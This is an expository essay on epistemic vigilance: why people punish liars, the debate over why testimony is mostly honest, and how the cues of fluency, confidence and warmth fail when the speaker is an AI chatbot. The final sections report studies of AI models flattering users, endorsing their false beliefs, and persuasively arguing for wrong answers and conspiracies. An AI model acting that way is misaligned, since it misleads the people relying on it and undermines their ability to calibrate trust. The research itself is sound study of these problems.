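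People who punish liars also tend to be honest themselves, so a liar is more likely to be punished in a group of honest people than among other liars. Among the Berkeley participants, who played both roles, 41% of those who had not lied as senders punished a lie, compared with 11% of those who had lied. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2004), in *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game*, found a similar division in a simpler game. Players who paid to punish liars told the truth more often than a purely selfish player would, while the rest behaved much as selfish players would. In the later experiment, when silence was cheap, about 88% of the messages from frequent punishers were true, compared with 52% from everyone else.

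The experiments differ in how well they rule out self-interest as a motive for punishing liars. Brandts and Charness never paired the same two people twice, so a receiver could gain nothing by teaching a sender to be honest. In *Enjoy the Silence*, the same six people played one another for 50 rounds, so punishing a liar might have made later messages more truthful.

Bystanders might also punish out of another selfish motive, envy of a player who has done well. When researchers controlled for this and other problems in one experiment, bystanders stopped punishing unfair players. Konishi and Ohtsubo (2015), in *Does dishonesty really invite third-party punishment?*, therefore repeated the test for dishonesty with a stricter design, and found that bystanders still punished dishonest players. Bystanders may punish less than victims do, though. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*,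 which dealt with unfairness rather than lying, people punished less often and spent less on punishment when the offender had wronged someone else.

### The price of misplaced confidence

A person can also lose credibility without anyone deciding that she lied. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, people judged witnesses in an invented court case. At first, they found a witness who was sure of everything more credible than one who admitted doubt about a detail. After learning that both were wrong about that detail, they found the one who had admitted doubt more credible.

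Colin Vullioud and colleagues found the same reversal with advice in 2017. Participants received identical advice from a confident adviser and a hesitant one, and mostly followed the confident one. After learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the hesitant adviser more. To test whether people blame confidence in particular or anyone who misled them, the researchers had participants in other trials choose between advisers who differed in competence. A competent adviser who turned out to be wrong lost less trust than a confident one.

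Vullioud and colleagues explain this by treating confidence as a commitment. Someone who says "I'm certain" invites others to rely on her word and accepts that they will trust her less if she is wrong. Confidence is therefore useful evidence, because people who often bluff will lose credibility. The hearer also doesn't have to decide whether it matters why a speaker was wrong, the question on which Morin and Mercier disagreed. He only has to compare how sure she sounded with whether she was right, though he does have to find that out and remember who told him.

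### Do people pay to punish outside the laboratory?

Players in these games can pay to punish because an experimenter has given them money and a way to take it from others. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that such behaviour is weak evidence about ordinary life. He was criticising the theory of strong reciprocity, which holds that people will give something up to reward fairness and punish unfairness even if they get nothing back. Guala accepted that people do this in experiments, but saw little sign that individuals sustain cooperation elsewhere by punishing others at a loss to themselves. He argued that people in small societies mostly rely on responses that demand little of the punisher, such as ridicule, gossip and avoidance.

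Wiessner's data support much of this. The Ju/'hoansi rarely criticised people who were merely lazy, although lazy people ate food that others had produced. She assessed how 124 cases of group punishment affected the punishers, and only 11 had bad consequences for them, usually tension or a break in sharing. But she thinks punishers rarely suffered because the Ju/'hoansi had learned to reduce the risks. They joked before they scolded, for example, and men often left it to women to criticise other men, because a quarrel between two men was more likely to turn violent.

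Wiessner also looked for selfish reasons to join in group criticism and found few. Nobody suffered for staying out, and people had mixed feelings about frequent critics, who didn't gain status. The most respected person in the camp was present for 45 of the conversations and stayed out of the criticism in 28 of them. She concludes that her evidence lends some support to strong reciprocity, but grants that critics benefit from a harmonious camp.

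Garfield and colleagues reply to Guala that physical punishment, fines and executions are far from rare in small societies without formal rulers. But they counted anything that left an offender worse off, whatever the punisher risked or gave up, and didn't separate punishment by individuals from punishment by courts or other institutions. So harsh punishment can be common even if hardly anyone makes a personal sacrifice to carry it out.

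Two field studies that they describe show how people can limit that sacrifice. Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield examined 444 offences among the Mentawai of Indonesia and found no evidence that outsiders punished the offenders. Victims or other aggrieved parties demanded compensation, and outsiders often mediated. Outsiders played a larger part in the 333 customary court cases that Wiessner studied among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, but they acted mainly to repair relationships. Some experimenters now let people punish for free. In *Punishing liars*, an experiment from 2018, receivers could cut a dishonest sender's pay to €2 without paying anything themselves, so the results can't show whether victims would pay to punish him.

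The most common penalties for lying benefit the person who imposes them, so the dispute matters less here than it might seem. A buyer who stops believing a dishonest dealer, or takes her business elsewhere, protects herself. Guala's objection applies to penalties that mainly help other people, such as suing the dealer over a small sum as a matter of principle. The laboratory evidence suggests that some people would do this, but it doesn't show how many would still sue if the case took months.

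### What makes punishment work

People can punish a liar, or warn others about him, only if they know who he is. If a sales team writes a misleading brochure together, a customer may be unable to tell who lied, and each member can blame the others.

For punishment to work, the liar must also have something to lose. Refusing to share meat hurts a man who depends on it, but would hardly trouble someone with plenty of his own food stored. The Ju/'hoansi depended on one another for food, so they could punish people with a few words. Wiessner thinks their methods would be insufficient in a larger society where people move around less.

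Punishment also has to be safe enough for people to carry out. With rapid social change and the arrival of alcohol, killings among the Ju/'hoansi increased enormously between 1993 and 2003, and offenders often faced few consequences. According to Wiessner, punishing them had become so risky that even people who would once have done it were unwilling to.

Finally, a penalty can deter only people who expect it and change their behavior in response. In *Nudging enforcers*, participants rolled a die and had an incentive to report a higher number than they got. Their initial reports were about 29% too high on average. When threatened with punishment, they revised their reports and removed roughly half of the exaggeration. Punishment can have less effect outside experiments. Among the Ju/'hoansi, only 15% of the cases of group punishment led to visible reform or a stated intention to reform, and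 people often broke the same rule again over the years.

Punishers seem to care whether offenders know they have been punished. In *The Value of Vengeance*, people punished more often and more heavily when the offender would find out. They also imposed secret fines, which satisfy the punisher but can't teach the offender anything.

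## Do these checks explain why most testimony is honest?

Vigilance, gossip and punishment all make lying riskier. But people might be almost as honest without them, if telling the truth came naturally or took less work than lying. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian and Dan Sperber debated this in the journal *Episteme* in 2013, and Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century answer still has defenders.

### Honest speakers or vigilant hearers?

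Reid held that people are naturally truthful and trusting. His modern defenders, as Sperber and colleagues explain, argue that words could hardly have acquired shared meanings unless people mostly used them truthfully. Nobody could learn what "rain" means from speakers who said it whatever the weather. This is a good reason to think most testimony is true, but it doesn't explain why speakers tell the truth when they would gain from lying.

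Sperber and colleagues think speakers are honest at least partly because vigilant hearers give them fewer chances to benefit from lying. *The Evolution of Testimony* (Michaelian, 2013) separates two versions of their argument. In the stronger version, lies would be so common without vigilance that hearers would be worse off listening, and communication would collapse. In the weaker version, hearers would still benefit from believing everyone, but they benefit more by filtering out some of the lies.

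Michaelian objects that both versions need hearers who are good at spotting lies, and people tell lies from truths correctly only about 54% of the time. On Bond and DePaulo's figures, if one statement in ten were a lie and a hearer rejected whatever sounded dishonest to him, lies would still make up about 9% of what he believed, and he would reject 39% of the truths.

Michaelian also doubts the evidence that children are vigilant. In Mascaro and Sperber's studies, the experimenters told the children beforehand that a puppet was mean or a liar, so the results don't show whether children can recognize a liar without a warning. Snap judgments of faces are no better evidence of vigilance. People tend to trust those with baby faces, and there is no obvious reason to think that baby-faced people are more honest.

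Michaelian argues that if hearers miss most lies and communication has survived anyway, lies must be rare. Surveys and diaries also suggest that most people seldom lie, apart from a few prolific liars. Michaelian's explanation is that lying burdens the speaker, who risks her reputation, feels bad about breaking a rule she has absorbed and, above all, has to think harder. Hearers monitor speakers only occasionally, when someone behaves oddly, because monitoring takes effort and questioning people closely is rude.

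Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, replied that the honesty of speakers is itself largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. The three views lead to different expectations about a community whose members stopped checking on one another:

| | Why most speakers are honest | If hearers stopped checking and punishing |
|---|---|---|
| **Reid** | They have a natural disposition to tell the truth | Little would change |
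| **Michaelian** | Lying takes effort, feels bad and risks a reputation | Lying would increase, but effort and conscience would limit it |
| **Sperber** | Vigilant hearers make lying unprofitable | Lying would increase greatly, and communication might collapse |

### What counts as vigilance

Michaelian and Sperber disagree less than they seem to, because they use "vigilance" differently. Suppose a man cancels dinner, saying he is ill, and his friend later learns that he was at the county fair and stops believing his excuses. Michaelian reserves "vigilance" for detecting lies as people tell them, and regards her discovery as only "a normal sensitivity to evidence". Her lost trust then counts as one of the penalties that keep speakers honest. For Sperber and colleagues, vigilance includes relying on what one knows of a speaker's past actions and reputation, so the same example can also support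 their view.

The wider meaning matters because hearers can deter lies even when they are poor at filtering them out. In the earlier example of when lying is worthwhile, the speaker gained 10 from a lie but lost 100 if it was discovered and the victim warned four others. She would lose on average by lying if the chance of discovery were just above one in ten, so hearers could miss almost nine lies in ten and still keep her honest. The 2017 paper *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* makes a similar point with a very simple model. Its agents don't remember past behaviour and don't care about being truthful, but they are willing to punish anyone who has just deceived them. Their signals become reliable if the punishment is harsh enough, but deception persists if it is milder.

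Michaelian accepts that punishment helps keep testimony honest, but points out that many claims are hard to verify and that people often forget who told them something. Michaelian therefore emphasises the mental effort of lying, drawing on a list by the psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues of reasons why lying takes effort. A liar has to suppress the truth, which comes to mind automatically, and keep the lie in mind. She also has to keep her story coherent, control her behaviour and watch how the hearer reacts.

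The second group of tasks undermines the argument. A liar needs a coherent story and a steady manner only because the hearer might not believe her, so some of the effort that Michaelian attributes to the speaker's own make-up depends on hearers being vigilant.

Michaelian also goes too far in concluding from lie-detection research that people don't adjust their trust to the situation. Judges in those experiments usually watch strangers on video and know nothing about their motives. People who know the motives adjust their trust a good deal, as the participants did when they heard about an adviser's bonus for recommending a credit card. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of people answer the same questions online, one after the other. A competitive incentive encouraged dishonest advice and made advice less influential. This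 result is awkward for Reid too, since a natural disposition to tell the truth should not give way so easily when people can gain by lying.

### When nobody can catch the liar

One way to test this is to see whether people still tell the truth when nobody can catch them lying. Economists have run dozens of experiments in which people earn more by misreporting something only they know, such as the result of a private die roll. People lie surprisingly little. Fear of getting caught can't fully explain this, although some participants may want to look honest even to an experimenter who could never prove that they lied.

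Sperber's side can still explain honesty that no one can check as a product of past vigilance. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar, 2016) suggests that because people benefit from being chosen as partners, and others choose carefully, people evolved to care about being well thought of and about thinking well of themselves. To think well of herself, a person judges her own behaviour as a wary partner would. This may lead her to report a die roll truthfully even when no one else can see it.

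If this is right, Michaelian describes what keeps a speaker honest today, and Sperber describes how she became honest. But this hypothesis is hard to test, because its defenders can attribute to past vigilance any honesty that present vigilance doesn't explain. *Watching the watchmen* argues that neither vigilance by others nor vigilance over oneself explains honesty. It says that such theories take too little account of "epistemic privilege", roughly the fact that a speaker knows things that others don't.

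Longer experiments could separate the views better. People could work for months in a setting where nobody could discover a lie. If they gradually became less honest, that would suggest their honesty had depended on other people's checks. If they stayed honest, Reid's or Michaelian's view would look more plausible. Another experiment could test whether the effort of making up a lie deters people. Vrij's group has shown that lies are easier to detect when the liar has more to think about, which confirms that lying is hard work but not that the work puts people off. If it does, people should lie more when they are given a ready-made lie.

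For now, the judgments listeners make about honesty as someone speaks seem to explain little of why people are honest. The risk of being found out later probably explains much more, at least where lies tend to come out. Neither explains why people refrain from lying when they are sure nobody will find out.

### How much of this evolved?

Sperber and colleagues say that a disposition to be vigilant probably evolved biologically alongside human communication. They argue mainly that communication could not have lasted without it. Michaelian also starts from the fact that communication lasted, but concludes that natural selection could have left hearers fairly trusting because speakers were mostly honest. That fact is consistent with both accounts, so the claim that vigilance evolved needs separate evidence.

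There is very little genetic evidence. In a 2011 study by Kogan and colleagues, which Michaelian describes, observers watched people for 20 seconds and rated how kind and trustworthy they were. They gave higher ratings to people with a gene variant that other research had linked to helpful behaviour. But the researchers did not know whether the people with the variant were more helpful. Even if they were, the result would not show that natural selection had favoured the ability to make such judgements.

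Research on animals offers a little more support. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop responding to alarm calls from an individual that has repeatedly given false alarms, so discounting unreliable signallers may be older than language. But Sperber and colleagues think the monkeys may be ignoring the calls as noise, which is simpler than understanding a warning and rejecting it.

The signs of vigilance in infants are also ambiguous, because a 16-month-old has already had plenty of time to learn from other people. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, published in 2021, identifies a pattern in the sound of speech that listeners take as a sign of unreliability, regardless of language. The pattern grabs their attention, which suggests an automatic mechanism that people share. But a widely shared reaction may still be inaccurate, just as people around the world wrongly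 believe that liars look away.

Other parts of the system are learned. Tariana speakers learn to mark how they know something, and the participants in Quebec adjusted their punishments to match those of others. Michaelian traces guilt about lying to norms that people pick up as they grow up. Sperber argued in 2019 that evolved dispositions and culture both shape most human mental skills.

The theory's boldest claim, that people have a set of specialized mechanisms for avoiding misinformation rather than a general ability to learn whom to trust, is still conjecture. Studies of memory for cheats tested for one such mechanism and found no clear evidence of it. Sperber and colleagues call several of their assumptions speculative, and Heintz and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis.

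Michaelian speculates that trusting people by default may have suited our ancestors, who lived in small groups where lies tended to come out afterwards. It may suit us less well, because we deal with many people only once.

### Reputations that feed on themselves

Sperber and colleagues share this worry about large populations. If John has a reputation as a liar in a small group, many members have dealt with him and can compare their experiences, so his behaviour can still change their opinion. In a large population, most people who repeat that he is a liar have never met him. They accept it because others do, and repeating it gives more people the same reason to accept it.

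People may simply be biased towards the majority view, as Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, have argued. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people may instead be vigilant mainly in face-to-face conversation. A hearer is likely to notice if two friends at the same table contradict each other, or if one is obviously repeating the other, but much less likely to notice this among a thousand strangers. On this account, people are vigilant towards popular beliefs, but in a "short-sighted" way.

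Vigilance towards the content of a claim can also fail. Normally, if an authority says something that conflicts with what a follower believes, the follower has to doubt either the claim or the authority. Someone who greatly admires the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan has a third option when he reads that "there is no such thing as a sexual relationship". He can assume that the sentence means something deep and leave it to experts to say what. He then accepts a claim that he understands too poorly to check against anything else he knows. Sperber and colleagues think that most religious beliefs are like this.

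They add that people who accept a popular idea may not be judging whether it is true. Agreeing with the neighbours is a sensible way to fit in. An obscure doctrine may even distinguish a group better than a plain fact, because outsiders are unlikely to share it.

### Are people gullible?

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, is more optimistic. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. They reject messages that conflict with their views or plans unless the speaker has earned their trust, shown expertise or given them good arguments. On his account, demagogues and advertisers mostly fail, and even Nazi propaganda barely affected its audience. An advertisement may get people to switch toothpaste, but only because the brands are almost identical and the choice hardly matters to them. He thinks many people who profess outlandish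 beliefs accept them only in name. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, Mercier believes misinformation is barely a problem today.

Swindlers are a harder case for Mercier, who admits that one took €20 from him by posing as a doctor who had lost his wallet. He compares this swindler to Samuel Thompson, who was active in New York and Philadelphia around 1850 and was the first person to be called a con man. Thompson greeted strangers like old acquaintances, complained that people no longer trusted one another, and bet that they wouldn't trust him with their watches. Some handed over their watches and never saw them again. Mercier thinks they may not have trusted Thompson completely, but were afraid of making a scene with a man of their own class.

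Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* draws the opposite lesson from the same story, that a deceiver can exploit good manners if they stop people from acting on their doubts. The review agrees that people are not especially gullible, but argues that their vigilance has encouraged more elaborate deception. It cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who argues that shamans give spectacular performances because they compete to convince observers that they can influence events nobody controls. It also describes the Mande blacksmith clans of West Africa, who go to great lengths to encourage belief in their mysterious powers, which helps keep outsiders from entering the trade. The blacksmiths generally believe in these powers themselves, so a hearer looking for signs of dishonesty would find none.

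The review also notes that the failure of propaganda in modern states is weak evidence about how people deceive one another face to face. People can be credulous about claims that fit what they already believe. *Gaming epistemic vigilance* (Szegofi, 2026) reports experiments in which two methods of disinformation worked, so deliberate deception sometimes succeeds.

Mercier is probably right that people take more care when they have more to lose, but care doesn't help someone who has no way to find out whether a claim is true. The buyer of a used car learns within weeks whether it runs. The parents of a sick child have far more at stake, but if the child recovers, they can't tell whether the treatment helped or the illness passed on its own. Mercier's case is therefore strongest where people get quick and clear feedback. It also rests on attempts at persuasion by humans, so it may not extend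 to AI systems.

### Certificates, courts and peer review

Few parents could judge a doctor's knowledge, however careful they were, but institutions can do some of the checking for them. Sperber and colleagues describe how better-qualified experts examine would-be doctors, surveyors and accountants, publicly certify those who pass, and punish people who falsely claim a certificate. A patient then needs to check only that the doctor has a certificate and that it is real. Mercier failed to check this when the fake doctor handed him a business card.

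Courts check the content of testimony by having each side look for evidence in its own favour and for weaknesses in the other's case, and by letting each question the other's witnesses. This makes use of people's bias towards their own side, which makes them unreliable when they reason alone. Courts also check the source, since a lawyer can attack a witness's reputation to weaken her testimony.

Scientific journals send papers to other researchers, who are supposed to judge only the content. But they often judge famous authors' papers less strictly, so some journals hide the authors' names. Whether a paper is published then affects its author's reputation, and researchers also rank the journals. Sperber and colleagues see web search as similar. A search engine can rank a page by how many others link to it, giving more weight to links from important pages. Users who know nothing about the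 method still rely on it because it has worked for them before.

All of these institutions depend on people who could be lazy or corrupt. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) suggests how to keep those people in check without an endless series of further checkers. In rural Japan, villagers had trouble stopping one another from overusing shared forests because it was hard to see who was doing it. They hired monitors, known as detectives, to catch and fine offenders. The villagers were likely to notice if a detective took bribes, because watching a few detectives was easier than watching the whole forest, and he would then lose his good name.

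Their mathematical model shows when this works. People in it differ in patience, which runs from 0 for someone who cares only about today to nearly 1 for someone who values tomorrow almost as much. In the most favourable case, a person behaves well if his patience is at least

cost of behaving well ÷ (chance that others see it × value of their future trust)

Suppose that a person gives up 0.5 by behaving well, others see it a quarter of the time, and their trust is worth 1. The patience required is 2, which nobody has, so everyone cheats. Now suppose that people can also contribute to an institution, which means giving up a third as much and being seen three times as often. Contributing requires a patience of only about 0.2, so most people will do it. If four-fifths of them contribute, and the institution turns each unit it receives into three units' worth of fines and monitoring, the patience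 needed to behave well falls from 2 to about 0.5, which many people have. If each unit yields only a third of a unit, the patience needed falls only to about 1.6, and everyone still cheats.

The model is about cooperation in general, but it also applies to testimony. A patient can't tell whether his doctor's advice is honest, whereas a medical board that sold certificates would probably leave evidence. The solution depends on the checkers being easier to observe than the people they check, and they aren't always. Journals, for example, usually keep reviewers' names secret so that they can criticize freely. A reviewer who approves a bad paper may therefore lose standing with the editor, but with nobody else.

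## What can a hearer's vigilance go on when the speaker is an AI?

A patient with a rash who can't judge a doctor's knowledge can at least check her certificate. If he asks a language model about the rash instead, he has little to go on except how the answer reads and how it compares with what he already knows.

Two recent papers argue that we can learn much less about a language model than about a person from how an answer reads. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls features such as fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals". They are honest because the model really does write fluently and has no commission to earn, but they don't indicate the knowledge or goodwill that they would in a person.

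Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, responds to Hugo Mercier's view that people are hard to fool. Kubsch agrees with Mercier about human speakers. A confident person risks her reputation, has interests that hearers can weigh, and loses their trust over time if she keeps being wrong. A language model can sound just as confident when none of this applies to it. So people's vigilance could be working normally and still fail, because the cues it relies on no longer indicate what they used to.

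Both papers partly blame training. Providers commonly refine a model by having people compare its answers, then rewarding the kind those people prefer. People like true answers, but they also like clear, confident and agreeable ones. Maynard cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which raters sometimes preferred a well-written, flattering answer to a correct one.

### Fluency

Someone who explains a difficult subject clearly and in good order has probably thought about it. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, borrows Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between being able to talk like an expert and being able to do an expert's work. People usually learn both together, so a physicist's way of writing is some evidence that she knows physics. A language model learns to write like an expert directly from text, and its false answers are as well written as its true ones.

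People have learned to discount some kinds of smooth talk, such as the claim that a product is the best in the world, because anyone can say it. Maynard thinks AI answers escape this suspicion because a page of technical prose looks as if it took expertise to write. Even readers who know that a model produced it in seconds may respond to how easily it reads. In research that Maynard cites, ease of reading made statements seem truer even to people who knew better.

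*Lost Before Translation* (2026) shows that polish can make a text seem more credible without any new evidence. The researchers had AI systems pass scientific texts about artificial sweeteners from one to another, and readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was cautious or assertive. Readers also thought the final versions had a more appropriate level of confidence, with average ratings rising from 3.72 to 4.74 for the cautious text and from 3.65 to 4.41 for the assertive one. But they were no more inclined to use the sweeteners, so polish may change how a text sounds more than what people do.

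### Confidence

A person who sounds certain stakes her credibility on what she says, but a model does not when it writes "certainly." Maynard adds that models have no inner doubt to express, so they write about obscure topics in the same tone as familiar ones.

The second claim may be too strong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models have a kind of internal confidence that affects what they do. But users see only the words a model produces. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model's stated confidence may be learned rhetoric that need not match any internal uncertainty. It also warns that users may trust a precise percentage too much, even if such percentages are accurate on average.

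*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested how confidence labels affect readers. Participants rated the accuracy of correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, some labelled high-confidence and others low-confidence. The average rating was 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. That difference is small, but correctness also had little effect, explaining less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too heavily on overconfident models in more than one language.

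### Warmth and agreement

Listening to someone's troubles takes time and attention, so a person who does it probably cares. A language model can be just as warm to a million people at once. A warm person can still give bad advice, and most of us know a friend who takes our side in every quarrel, but we can learn that about a friend and allow for it.

Sycophancy is the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had decided that every one of these writers had behaved badly, but the models cleared them 51% of the time on average. Even if the models also cleared everyone who had behaved well, a favourable verdict would only about double the odds that the writer was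 in the right (100/51). A writer who started with even odds should then be about 66% confident of being in the right.

People don't discount a model's verdict for being sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one more willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic model judged themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. In a companion experiment, 804 people who read about invented conflicts showed the same pattern.

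More flattery doesn't always win more trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. In another, 198 people got its comments on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But the flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. On one standard test, the ordinary version sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version.

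Participants changed their opinions about equally often with either version, although those who talked to the accurate one were more likely to become less sure of themselves. Their emails were also equally good. So preferring an agreeable adviser did no measurable harm in these tasks, perhaps because the adviser had little to get wrong.

People also notice flattery when it is heavy enough. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read replies to personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. They recognized the increase in flattery and thought less of the replies once it became heavy. In most conditions the most flattering replies even seemed less warm. The vigilance people use on human flatterers seems to work here too, but a provider that trains a model on users' preferences has an incentive to keep the flattery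 below the level users notice.

A model's warmth may not indicate how reliable it is. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. But in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth was the cause. They found that extra training made models less reliable even when it left the tone neutral, and that training better matched to the task could improve both empathy and accuracy.

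### Having nothing to gain

In their credit card experiment, Oktar and colleagues found that people trust advice less when the adviser earns a bonus from it. Maynard points out that a language model has no visible stake in what the user believes, so it doesn't arouse the suspicion that a salesman does.

Our reasons for trusting a disinterested person don't carry over to an AI model. Such a person has no reason to mislead us and at least some reason not to. A model without interests has no selfish motive to mislead us, but it also has no concern for us that would keep it honest. Its output depends on its training, which may have rewarded pleasing the user, and on its instructions, which the user may never see. Its provider does have interests. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people rate sycophantic models as less biased, so they may mistake agreement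 with their own views for neutrality.

People who distrust other people may find this apparent neutrality especially attractive. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations and asked whom they would turn to for guidance. The choices were an AI system such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. They preferred AI for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral ones.

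The researchers looked closely at three situations in which most students chose AI. Students who had earlier reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it. The researchers call this "deferred trust", meaning that people who lose trust in others transfer it to AI. The evidence for it is thin. The researchers' statistical models scored only 0.54 to 0.63 at distinguishing students who chose AI from those who didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The students also never received any advice, and a correlation can't show that distrust of people caused the choice.

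### Do the cues win people over?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to all these cues together. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser had instructions to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was right.

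In one of the four experiments, the adviser was a language model for some participants and another participant for others. People ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when it was the model and 65% of the time when it was a person. The gap was wider, at 83% against 50%, in the first conversation where participant and adviser disagreed, when participants knew nothing yet about the adviser's reliability. Nobody had told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the model guessed correctly, so their trust didn't come from mistaking it for a person.

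Some of this trust made sense. Even when arguing for a correct answer, the human advisers, who were ordinary members of the public, said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. But the model was better at defending wrong answers too. On the last question, it persuaded people of a wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with 33% for the human advisers. They did worst, at 26%, when defending a wrong answer they had themselves rejected earlier. Whether they sounded insincere or ran out of arguments, their difficulty protected the hearer, and a model that can argue fluently for either side offers less of that protection.

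Conversations in which the model flattered the participant were more likely to end in agreement, even when the flattery came in its first message. Jones and colleagues didn't randomly assign participants to be flattered, so they can't say whether the flattery caused the agreement.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies that support its title. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that the information might be inaccurate. Jones and colleagues likewise told their participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. These studies show that a general warning isn't enough, but they don't refute Maynard's expectation that explicit warnings make people more vigilant, because everyone in them received the same warning. Earlier research by Costello and colleagues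 found that conversations with AI can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

### What checking the content can still do

If the cues about the speaker are unreliable, hearers can fall back on judging the claim. Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time, and imagines three answers:

| Answer | Correct? | What the student's check finds |
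|---|---|---|
| Some of the energy turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor | Yes | It fits what she knows |
| Each bounce simply uses up some of the energy | No | It conflicts with the principle that energy is never lost |
| By the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work as the ball rises, so some energy dissipates | No | It doesn't clearly fit or conflict |

The student can easily accept the first answer and reject the second if she knows that energy is conserved. The third is harder because it uses correct terms and doesn't bring the relevant facts to mind. To find the mistake, she has to work out that the ball regains on the way down exactly the kinetic energy it lost to gravity on the way up. If she can't, Kubsch thinks she should leave the question open and take it to someone who can. The danger is that she may sense something is wrong but accept the answer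 because its vocabulary is impressive.

The check is only as reliable as the hearer's beliefs. A student who thinks energy gets used up will accept the second answer and may doubt the first.

Magnus reaches a similar conclusion from a real exchange. In 2023 ChatGPT attributed the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows nothing about the thesis can see from its name that this is wrong. But Magnus thinks that checking plausibility can only give a reader reason to reject a chatbot's claim, not to accept it. When a sincere person says something plausible, her saying it is a further reason to believe it, but a chatbot gives no reliable sign of whether it is reporting a fact or guessing.

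The experiments by Jones and colleagues are consistent with this. When participants were 50% sure of their own answer, arguing for the truth made the model more persuasive by an estimated 1 percentage point. When they were 90% sure, the advantage was about 17 points. Nearly all of the difference came from people who were confident and right. People who were confident and wrong were not much harder to persuade than those who were unsure. So content checks do work on AI, but mostly for people who already know the answer and tend to have less need to ask.

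In three of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. This first evidence counts against Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users might be more easily influenced, because they use AI more, trust their own judgment and are good at finding reasons for what they have come to believe.

### Can people learn when to trust an AI?

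Vigilance is partly learned. Maynard notes that people became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and that they could in principle learn to read AI the same way if its answers contain patterns they can learn.

Under favourable conditions, people can learn how far to discount an AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots for one second, then an AI's judgment of which colour had more dots and how confident it was. Participants had to say whether the AI was right, and found out immediately whether they were correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's stated confidence could help. When the AI was overconfident, participants were correct 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten.

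Participants found it much harder to learn that confidence was a bad sign. When the AI was less likely to be right the more confident it was, they improved only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them never learned the pattern. They had started out assuming, as most people do, that higher confidence means higher accuracy.

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn as much from conversation. For the first four questions, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. It then disagreed with the participant about a fifth. In some conditions, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and in others they didn't. The table shows how often they adopted the model's answer to the fifth question:

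| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was sure about, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers trusted the bad adviser much less, although it still persuaded most of those who were unsure. People who didn't see the answers treated good and bad advisers alike (the 10-point gap in the last row could easily be chance). Trust started high, so people mainly learned to lower it.

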